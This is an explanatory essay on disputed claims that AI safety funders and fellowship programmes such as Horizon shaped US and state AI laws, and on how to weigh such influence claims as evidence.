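# Claims about the AI safety community's influence on AI law, and how to weigh them as evidence

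## The dispute over who shaped AI laws

Since 2022 the US government, California and New York have written rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and for the chips that train them. People disagree about who shaped those rules. Some journalists, companies and politicians credit or blame the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocates, nonprofits and funders who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Critics say a few wealthy donors paid for the experts who advised lawmakers, and that those experts steered the law toward the donors' concerns. People inside the community give other accounts, some claiming success and others only modest influence. Most people who discuss the question publicly gain something from one answer or the other.

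### The organisations

Much of the dispute concerns effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became a major focus later, chiefly among "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe, as Scribner explained in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

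The effective altruism movement and the AI safety community overlap, but they are different groups. Many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI, and some prominent people in AI safety reject the label "effective altruist". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, insists he is not a member of the movement. Yet *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 put him at the movement's foundation. So a claim that effective altruists wrote a law and a claim that AI safety advocates wrote it may concern different people.

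The largest funder involved is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes and had worked on AI safety since 2015. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that by October 2023 it had spent over $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models. Some of its money has gone to each of the three organisations that critics name most often.

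The first is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The university's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* says that CSET opened in early 2019 on a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy and that its founding director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. About two years later, CSET announced that its total funding would pass $100 million and that former staff were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress.

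Matheny went on to lead RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that grew out of a US Army Air Forces project and became independent in 1948. RAND is far bigger than the other organisations discussed here. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* put its revenue at about $556 million for the fiscal year ending in September 2025, and federal agencies supplied 92% of its US contract and grant revenue. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put part of it into a technology policy training programme. Three other gifts on the same terms bring the total to $24 million. This total is small relative to RAND's budget, but money that a chief executive can direct freely may matter more to one line of research than its share of revenue suggests.

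The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the smallest of the three and has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. It trains people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and similar fields, then pays for them to spend a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, who had earlier helped to launch CSET, described the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get roughly ten weeks of part-time training, then they and the host offices choose each other. Most drew a base salary of $105,000. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and put almost $3 million into the 2022 class, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently and that Horizon takes no policy positions. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised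 places for 2027.

Some smaller groups don't depend on Open Philanthropy's money. Matsakis found several new think tanks emerging in 2023. The co-founder of one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding it himself, and another, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, started with donations from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

The funding and career links are public and easy to confirm. People disagree about what effect they had on any particular law.

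### The policies

Five measures come up again and again.

| Measure | Dates | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | The Commerce Department issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022 and has revised them since | Restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them |
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government |
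| California's SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Would have required safety plans for the costliest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm |
| California's SB 53 | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

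The export controls differ from the other items on the list because their official purpose has little to do with the AI safety community. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified them by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own citizens. They are on the list because some safety groups also wanted tighter chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that national security hawks and effective altruists tend to agree on this. When two groups ask for the same policy and get it, the outcome alone can't show whether either group influenced the decision, or which one did.

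The export controls have also kept changing. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) reports that the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and about three months later told Nvidia that it could resume shipping its H20 processor. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules on sales to third-party data centres abroad in November 2026. Someone who says that the safety community "shaped the export controls" therefore has to specify which version of the controls they mean.

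### The accusations

The charge of undue influence reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico published an investigation of Horizon's fellows. Lazzaro (2023) reported its findings in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and Matsakis's report on the new think tanks came out the same week. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration took up the theme in September 2026 with a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Critics in 2023 feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology firms now, whereas officials in 2026 objected that the movement wanted to regulate those firms too strictly.

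### What an evaluator needs to know

An influence claim is a statement that some person, group or funder changed a policy outcome. "Changed" implies counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person, group or funder in question. Many statements in this dispute sound like influence claims but don't say that anyone changed an outcome. A Horizon fellow's work in a senator's office is a fact about staffing. Americans for Responsible Innovation was stating an ambition when it wrote in a job listing that it planned to become a major player in AI policy.

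Funders need that quantity to decide where their money goes. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (late 2020), Open Philanthropy explained that it funds "practice and influence" as well as research, to make companies and governments more likely to put good ideas into effect. It judged such grants by expected benefit per dollar. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit drops to 20 units, at $50,000 each.

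The example works only if the grant causes the benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant supports a bill worth 100 units, and the bill has a 40% chance of passing with the grant's help. If it would have had a 30% chance without the grant, the grant raised its chance by ten percentage points. That is worth 10 units, at a cost of $100,000 each. A funder who credits the grant with the full 40% will overestimate its benefit by a factor of four.

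Voters have a different reason to ask who shaped AI laws. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, as Lazzaro explained, and many of Politico's sources called the practice a conflict of interest. One can object to privately paid staff in public offices whatever they do there. The more serious charge, that private money changed the law, depends on what would have happened without the fellows. If a senator would have backed the same bill anyway, the arrangement may still be improper, but it didn't change the bill.

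Even in a celebrated case, it can be unclear what would have happened without the funders. Open Philanthropy's model of success was the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for former Soviet states to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. Two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force whose report was written by the future defence secretary Ash Carter and others. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed afterwards to help the senators' staff draft the bill. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". A named legislator describing on the record what moved him is about as good as evidence of influence gets. But a book that Carter later wrote with William Perry, which Open Philanthropy quoted in a footnote, adds that the two senators and their staff "were working on a similar scheme" already. The foundations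 may have rescued the idea, improved it, or sped up a law that was coming anyway.

### Why the record is thin

Testimony like Nunn's is scarce for the AI measures, especially the federal ones. Officials and legislative staff settle most of the wording in private, and staff rarely talk publicly about who suggested what. Agencies' public explanations are of limited use. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2022 chip controls, it mentioned consulting allies and promised to work with industry, but named no outside researchers. An agency would probably write its press release that way whether or not a think tank had supplied the idea.

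Reporters fill the gap with unnamed sources. Matsakis learned from "a person familiar with the matter" that two think tanks with ties to Open Philanthropy's money had been coordinating, and neither replied to a request for comment. Curi and Caputo obtained the 2026 White House memo and attributed it only to a Trump political adviser from outside the White House. Evaluators on the donors' side have a related problem. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support Horizon, draws on interviews with current and former fellows and other people in the policy world. All of them praised Horizon's ability to secure good placements. The fellows are well placed to know about that, but they also owe Horizon their jobs, and good placements don't show that Horizon changed any law.

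This is why so much of the available evidence consists of motivated claims, which are claims about influence that benefit the speaker if believed, whether or not they are true. CSET's director was announcing a larger grant when he said that policymakers "have relied on this research to make decisions". A Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were dangerous had invested in an AI company. Neither fact makes the speaker wrong or dishonest, since CSET's research may well have guided decisions and an investor can sincerely dislike a movement.

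Denials need the same care. RAND states that it does not advocate for specific policies, and adds that this allows leaders to trust its work. Zwetsloot says that Horizon leaves fellows and hosts to set their own agenda, and saying so protects the programme's access to offices of both parties. Both statements may be accurate, but the organisations would have reason to make them even if they weren't.

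### Random error and distortion

A natural response to unreliable witnesses is to collect more of them. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error they make. Random error scatters estimates on both sides of the truth: a reporter mishears a date, or a staffer misremembers which meeting came first. Distortion pushes them all the same way. If T is the true influence, each source's estimate is

estimate = T + b + e

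where b is the distortion that the sources share and e is a random error, different for each source. In the average of n independent estimates the typical size of the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The distortion b stays exactly as large as it was.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Say that a group's work raised a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and that each source's random error is typically 20 points. With 25 independent sources the average will usually land within about 4 points of the truth, and with 100 sources within about 2. Now let every source also gain from exaggeration and overshoot by 30 points. The average of 100 sources comes out near 40, still with only about 2 points of scatter, so an evaluator who trusted it would be both confident and badly wrong. (The sources also have to be independent. A dozen articles that repeat one investigation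 repeat its random errors too.)

Distortions in opposite directions don't reliably cancel either. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, but accusers put it at 40 on average and insiders, who prefer to look harmless, put it at zero. If 80 accusers and 20 insiders speak up, the overall average is 32. If 20 accusers and 80 insiders do, it is 8. The average mostly reflects how many people from each side spoke. To do better, an evaluator needs some idea of how much each group is likely to overstate or understate the effect, or evidence from sources with no stake in the answer.

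## From funding to a changed law: what an influence claim has to show

"Donor-funded fellows shaped the bill" combines six claims, one for each step of influence, and each needs its own evidence. The first three are that a donor paid for a fellow, that the fellow worked in the office that wrote the bill, and that the fellow dealt with that bill and with the people deciding on it. The other three are that something the fellow proposed went into a draft, that legislators adopted the draft, and that they would have adopted something else, or nothing, without the fellow.

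| Step | What has to be true | Records that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The donor paid for the person or the work | Grant records, tax filings, audited accounts |
| Placement | The person worked in the office at the relevant time | Staff lists, the fellowship's own lists, confirmation from the office |
| Access | The person worked on the policy and could reach those deciding it | Calendars, emails, attendance lists, accounts from colleagues |
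| Text | The person's words or ideas went into a draft | Successive drafts, marked-up copies, memos that predate the draft |
| Decision | People with authority adopted that part of the draft | Votes, signatures, the final law |
| Counterfactual influence | The outcome would have been different without the person | Earlier positions, rival drafts, similar offices that had no such person |

Funding is usually the easiest step to confirm. Open Philanthropy's published grant record for the fellowship that became Horizon's lists the sum ($2,869,940), the date (January 2022), and the fellows' names and host organisations. A funder has little reason to invent a payment that critics will hold against it, so the record establishes who paid and where most of the first fellows went, but not what they did there. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one early fellow helped run the health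 department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks. That fellow was funded and placed in government but had no evident part in AI law.

Each of the later steps can also happen without the next. An aide can attend every meeting on a bill without contributing to its text. A clause that the aide did write can be dropped in committee. If it passes, it may have replaced a similar clause that a colleague had ready, in which case the aide wrote part of the law without changing its effect.

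Some routes to influence skip steps. An adviser can change a senator's vote in conversation without drafting anything, and an outside researcher can supply text without a placement. But every step on a given route has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a fellow's funding and placement are certain and, using invented numbers, there is a 90% chance that the fellow worked on a bill, then a 50% chance that the fellow's ideas went into it, a 40% chance that Congress passed that part, and a 30% chance that Congress wouldn't have passed it otherwise. The chance that this fellow changed the law is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 5%. Fifteen such fellows, working independently on different bills, would have about a 57% chance of changing at least one law between them. The claim that a named fellow changed the law can therefore be improbable even when the vaguer claim that the programme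 changed some law is more likely than not.

### Politico's investigation of Horizon

The best-known influence claim about Horizon comes from Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023). Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main deputies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

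All this is solid evidence of funding and placement. Open Philanthropy's grant record matches the sum, and the organization named the 15 fellows in the first class and said where each was going. Several of the offices discussed their fellows with Bordelon.

Evidence of access is less complete. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 showed at least two Horizon fellows, who worked for Rounds and Heinrich. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would be "drafting legislation", but that described the job in advance. Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills" but didn't identify any clause that a fellow had written.

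The offices' replies varied. Young's spokesperson said the fellow there worked on biosecurity, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was mostly helping with the senator's role on a biotechnology commission. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions. The House Science Committee's spokesperson confirmed that its fellow worked on AI, under the direction of policy staff. Heinrich's office said the senator "is the decider" and that senior aides supervised the fellow. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, only that the senator made "his own, independent decisions". Rounds's office didn't respond.

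The general statements of independence are as easy to make as RAND's and Horizon's. The answers from Young's office and the Commerce Committee deserve more weight, because they were specific and colleagues could have contradicted them. They also weaken the article's case, since Young's office is one of the three that made the placements politically significant, and if its reply was accurate, the fellow there had little to do with AI bills.

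Bordelon's most detailed evidence of access concerned Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who wasn't a fellow. In April 2023 Alstott emailed members of another philanthropic network a detailed proposal for licensing AI, and wrote that about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" had already received it. RAND confirmed the email. The email shows that a written proposal existed and, on Alstott's word, that congressional staff had it. To reach the text step, someone would have to compare the proposal with a bill and show that the bill's drafters had drawn on it. Senator Mitt Romney later said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is a legislator's own account of what moved him, though "underscored" suggests he was already afraid.

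The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" is about decisions, and in October 2023 there were few to examine. Bordelon described plans and negotiations, and the critics in the article mostly described what they feared would happen. Four days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", omitting Bordelon's qualifier "appear".

Even if Congress had passed a licensing law, the fellows' part in it would have been hard to isolate. Matheny and other researchers at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy favoured licensing, but so did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had personally urged Congress to adopt it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it. Blumenthal's partner on the licensing plan was Senator Josh Hawley, and Bordelon reported no Horizon fellow in Hawley's office. An evaluator would have had to separate one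 fellow's effect from Altman's lobbying and from what the two senators already believed.

The ethics objections need much less evidence. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows, and suggested imagining a pro-Israel lobby that paid for foreign policy staff through a foundation.

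Zwetsloot answered that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that it didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Zwetsloot didn't say what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. His answers are about Horizon's intentions, and Stretton's rule would apply regardless of those.

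### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner made a similar argument about a particular bill, under a headline that said Horizon had "secured influence". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Legislators then added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation.

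The funding is again well documented. Horizon received seed money from Open Philanthropy, and the Examiner found that Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna's, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The placement isn't in dispute either. But the article doesn't describe what the fellow worked on, so even access is unproven, and it cites no draft or memo. The Senate's version of a defence bill also isn't a final decision, since it isn't law until the House agrees and the president signs.

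The Examiner also reported that Banks's office, while it was hosting the fellow and before it drafted the bill, had written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. The timing is consistent with the fellow having influenced Banks, but also with Banks having already been pursuing the subject, which Warren, a Democrat with very different politics, was pursuing too. Only Banks's record from before the fellow arrived would help show which is right, and the article doesn't cover that period.

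The office's silence is probably weak evidence that the fellow helped to write the bill. It would be informative if offices where the fellow helped stayed silent much more often than offices where the fellow didn't, but there is little reason to think they do. Press staff leave many questions unanswered, a "no" invites further questions, and a "yes" would give a temporary aide credit for the senator's bill. Suppose the fellow helped in 20 of 100 offices like Banks's, and that 90% of those 20 would ignore the question, as would 75% of the other 80. That makes 18 silent offices where the fellow helped and 60 where the fellow didn't. After hearing nothing, an evaluator should raise the chance that the fellow helped only from 20% to 18 in 78, or 23%.

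In a comparable case, Bordelon asked Senator Mark Kelly's office in 2023 about an AI fellow from a different programme, and nobody replied. The fellow, Kiri Wagstaff, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, later gave a public talk about the job. The slides (Wagstaff 2026) list technical analysis of proposed AI bills, along with work on NASA, commercial space and aviation. They are useful evidence of access, and the work they describe is ordinary for a science adviser.

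Elsewhere in the article, the Examiner cited stronger evidence from Horizon's profiles of its fellows. One profile said that a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", and another mentioned a fellow's research on those controls at the Commerce bureau that administers them. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. The profiles show that two fellows worked on the policy itself, although the committee may well have assigned the work because its members already favoured controls. Nor can one assume that a fellow shares the donor's aims, since a source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and the article noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation of AI.

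### Offices that want AI advice ask for AI fellows

If every AI fellow in Congress worked for a member who sponsors AI bills, the pattern would fit two explanations equally well. Fellows might produce the bills, or members who care about AI might seek out AI fellows. Economists and political scientists call the second explanation selection, and it is the main rival explanation for most of the patterns that critics point to.

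Fellowships almost certainly involve some selection, because an office with no interest in the subject has little reason to take part. Like Horizon, older programmes let fellows and host offices choose each other. According to AGU (2017), a society of earth and space scientists that sponsors congressional fellows, offices seeking a fellow meet the candidates at a mixer, the fellows set up interviews, and a placement follows when a fellow accepts an offer.

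Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is a clear recent example. In June 2026 he introduced a bill requiring leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored a bill requiring them to keep the ability to shut their models down, and he was also backing three bills on export controls. By October he was recruiting a fellow to work only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*). Anyone who examines his office in 2027 will probably find an AI fellow and several AI bills, but at least five of those bills will be older than the fellowship. Moran is hiring directly rather than through Horizon, but an office's reasons for wanting a specialist are much the same either way.

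Fellows are sometimes matched to offices more loosely. *Trading startups for statutes* describes a technologist who applied for a fellowship in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. The more a placement depends on chance, the more we can learn about the fellow's effect from the office's later behaviour.

Selection and influence can also occur together. A member who already wants to regulate AI may write a stricter or more workable bill with an expert on staff. An office that doesn't get a fellow still takes advice from someone. Moore (2021), in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, recalled preparing a congressman for a difficult vote on a cybersecurity bill in 2013. Moore looked for someone in Congress who could explain the technical terms, found nobody, and asked a technology company's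 lobbyist. For an office in that position, counterfactual influence is the difference between the fellow's advice and the lobbyist's, and it could be large even if the fellow never pushed a view of their own.

### Other fellowships in the same offices

Moore later founded TechCongress, which pays for technologists to work in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run science fellowships for half a century. Both organizations are useful comparisons because their money comes from elsewhere.

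Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that AAAS created a special group of six AI fellows that autumn. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who also advised OpenAI, had proposed the idea to the association's chief executive over dinner in July and then helped raise the money. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing fellows or offices. TechCongress takes no corporate money and says its funders don't influence placements either. The most recent figures for the Horizon Institute for Public Service are its own. It reported more than 80 placements since 2022 in an early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, and more than 100 fellows and alumni in the call for applicants that Binghamton University circulated in July 2026. The TechCongress total below comes from *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

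| Programme | Money | Fellows placed | Hosts among Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, other donors since | More than 80 since 2022, in Congress, agencies and think tanks | All four in 2023 |
| TechCongress | Foundations; no funder above 20% of the budget | 140 since 2016, all in Congress | All four, at various times |
| AAAS's AI group | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | 6 in 2023, all in the Senate | Heinrich and Rounds |

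Horizon's total includes fellows placed in think tanks and federal agencies, so it overstates the programme's presence in Congress. The Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. TechCongress has placed about nine times as many people in Congress, though over a longer period and to work on every kind of technology.

The overlap in hosts is more informative. TechCongress lists all four senators from Bordelon's October article among the offices where its fellows have served, and its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists another fellow with Rounds. Fellows backed by funders with different interests ended up in the same few offices, as one would expect if those offices were looking for technical staff. This isn't conclusive, because any funder who wanted to affect AI law would also aim for the senators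 leading on it, as AAAS's programme did. But it weakens the idea that a Horizon fellow's presence in one of these offices needs a special explanation.

The overlap also makes credit harder to assign. In late 2023 Heinrich and Rounds each had a fellow from Horizon and another from AAAS's group. If either senator had changed position on AI that winter, a critic of effective altruism could have blamed the Horizon fellow, and a critic of the technology industry could have blamed the AAAS fellow. The funding was not fully separate either, since Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch its AI group.

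TechCongress makes bolder claims about its fellows than Bordelon made about Horizon's. On its website, it credits them with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which Altman testified, helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies, and "driving enactment" of a 2021 law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The first claim is about access, the second about text and the third about a decision. TechCongress benefits from all three, so they need the same checking as an accusation would.

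### Evidence that could separate selection from influence

An office's own history is the natural place to start. If Banks had called for limits on chip sales before the fellow arrived, the fellow explains less of the GAIN AI Act. If the office had ignored the subject and took it up within months, the fellow explains more. But interest in AI rose all over Congress in 2023, so offices with fellows need comparing with similar offices that had none. Say that offices with AI fellows went from an average of two AI bills a year to six, while comparable offices went from two to five. The estimated effect of a fellow is then

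(6 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 1 bill a year

and not the four that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. Bills are a crude measure, and the calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in step. Offices that seek out an AI fellow may be the very ones about to become more active.

A better comparison would use offices that sought a fellow and didn't get one. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from Harvard's People Lab, makes a similar comparison for the fellows themselves. It uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US programmes to compare fellows with similarly motivated finalists who weren't selected. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. Since the finalists had also wanted to work in government, motivation alone can't easily explain the gap.

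That study measured careers rather than laws, but one could apply its design to offices. Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS presumably know which offices interviewed their fellows but didn't get them. But fellows may prefer powerful members, so the offices that lose out could differ in ways that affect the result. And with only about fifteen Horizon placements in congressional offices, a modest effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

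Another test is whether an office's work on a policy stops when a fellow leaves. Kevin Kosar, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave Congress within a year or two. If the work stops then, that suggests the fellow was driving it, though the office may just have had nobody else to do it. The test can't be applied when the office hires the fellow permanently, as the Senate Commerce Committee did.

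Drafts are the most direct evidence of influence on a single bill. If a clause is missing from one draft, appears in a fellow's memo and is then added to the next draft, that would establish the text step. Emails showing that the senator's other aides had opposed the clause would be some evidence of counterfactual influence. Outsiders rarely see such papers, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress and they become public only if an office or a former aide releases them. The Act does cover federal agencies, including the Commerce bureau where one of the Examiner's two fellows worked, but agencies can often withhold internal drafts.

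In 2021 Moore asked the House to create a public register of every congressional fellow with outside pay, showing the original source of the money, any organisations it passed through, the amount and the office where the fellow worked. The Congressional Research Service had noted in 2019 that no central list of congressional fellowships existed. Moore's register would record funding and placements for every programme, which reporters now have to piece together from websites. To help separate selection from influence, it would also have to record which offices had asked for a fellow and not received one.

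## Why opponents overstate the safety community's power

The headlines on Bordelon's article and the Washington Examiner's both credited the donors with more power than the reporting showed. Critics of the AI safety community exaggerate its power too often for chance to be a good explanation. Some make the claim because they know it is useful, and others believe it because people in a political fight tend to misjudge the other side.

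Someone who exaggerates the safety community's power on purpose may make a milder claim in private or change the claim to suit the audience, so memos and internal messages are worth checking. A sincere speaker says much the same thing everywhere and usually has real evidence, but reads too much into it. A campaign can also be strategic even if everyone who speaks for it is sincere, because its organisers choose whom to amplify.

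### The devil shift

Political opponents tend to overrate each other's power and malice, a sincere error that political scientists call the devil shift. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin named it in *The Devil Shift* (1987) and tested it with a survey of people involved in environmental disputes around Lake Tahoe. The researchers expected respondents to impugn their opponents' motives, and to judge their opponents' conduct more harshly than others in the same policy field did. Respondents were also expected to rate their opponents as more influential, and themselves as less influential, than others did. The researchers predicted that this distortion would grow as the two sides' beliefs moved further apart. The answers broadly fitted these expectations.

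Researchers can measure the devil shift by comparing opponents' view of a group with the view of everyone else in the field. Suppose a researcher asks everyone involved in a bill to rate each group's influence from 1 to 10. If a group's opponents give it 8 on average and everyone else gives it 5, the opponents' devil shift is 3 points. But the baseline of 5 only measures the group's reputation, so if the whole field overestimates the group's influence, this method will miss that part of the error.

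Sabatier's later work linked the shift to a finding from psychology that losses weigh more heavily on people than gains of the same size. Each side remembers the votes it lost and concludes that its opponents must be formidable, so each can feel weaker than the other.

Later research examined what makes the shift larger or smaller. *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold, Sciarini and Varone, 2016) compared Swiss policy processes to look for features of the people involved and of the process that make it worse. *Of devils, angels and brokers* (Gronow and colleagues) examined how an organisation's position in a policy network affects its misjudgements of influence. Both treat the shift as variable, so an evaluator can't subtract a standard amount from every hostile claim.

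People misjudge who belongs to political groups, even though that is easier to check than influence. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Ahler and Sood found that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were, and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. People made larger errors about the opposing party. Experiments suggested that they believed these numbers and weren't just insulting the other side. When partisans learned the true figures, they saw their opponents as less extreme. So even a very inaccurate claim about an opponent is weak evidence that the speaker is lying.

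### What each kind of accuser gains

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a debate among many competing factions, several of which attack the safety community for incompatible reasons.

Overstating the safety community's power lets officials who oppose regulation dismiss a worry without answering it. In September 2026 a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and President Trump said of the fear that AI would take over the world that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner reported. According to Forlini, the administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown could sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just called for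 slower development, and attacking a small philosophical movement is easier than explaining why three of the people building the technology are wrong about it.

The best evidence of strategy is the White House memo that Curi and Caputo obtained. Its author wrote it with the president in mind and said that effective altruists put "shrimp over families". It lists abortion and veganism among the movement's offences without tying either to Amodei, the memo's main target. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. The author evidently picked material for its effect on a conservative reader, but may still have believed it. Some of the caricature has a factual basis. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left.

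AI companies and their political groups benefit if lawmakers see safety advocates as a front for someone else's interests. In October 2025, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, separately questioned the motives of safety groups. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, summarised their charge as being that some advocates serve themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. On the companies' side, Leading the Future is a network of political committees that wants a single federal law to override state ones. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists donations to it of $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman.

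Journalists get a better story from a donor who is secretly behind nonprofits than from one who publishes its grants to them. The change of wording can be small. Crozier (2026) is headlined *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, while the article's summary says that allies of Anthropic "backed" the organisations. Backing means funding, the first step of influence, but "behind" suggests that the backers also decide what the groups say.

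Some critics want more attention for harms that AI is already causing. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research as a sign of how much talk of superintelligence affects where resources go. Organisations that work on present harms compete for the same funders and lawmakers' time, so they gain if the attention paid to catastrophe looks bought. The sum is documented, but it doesn't show whether lawmakers neglected anything because of it.

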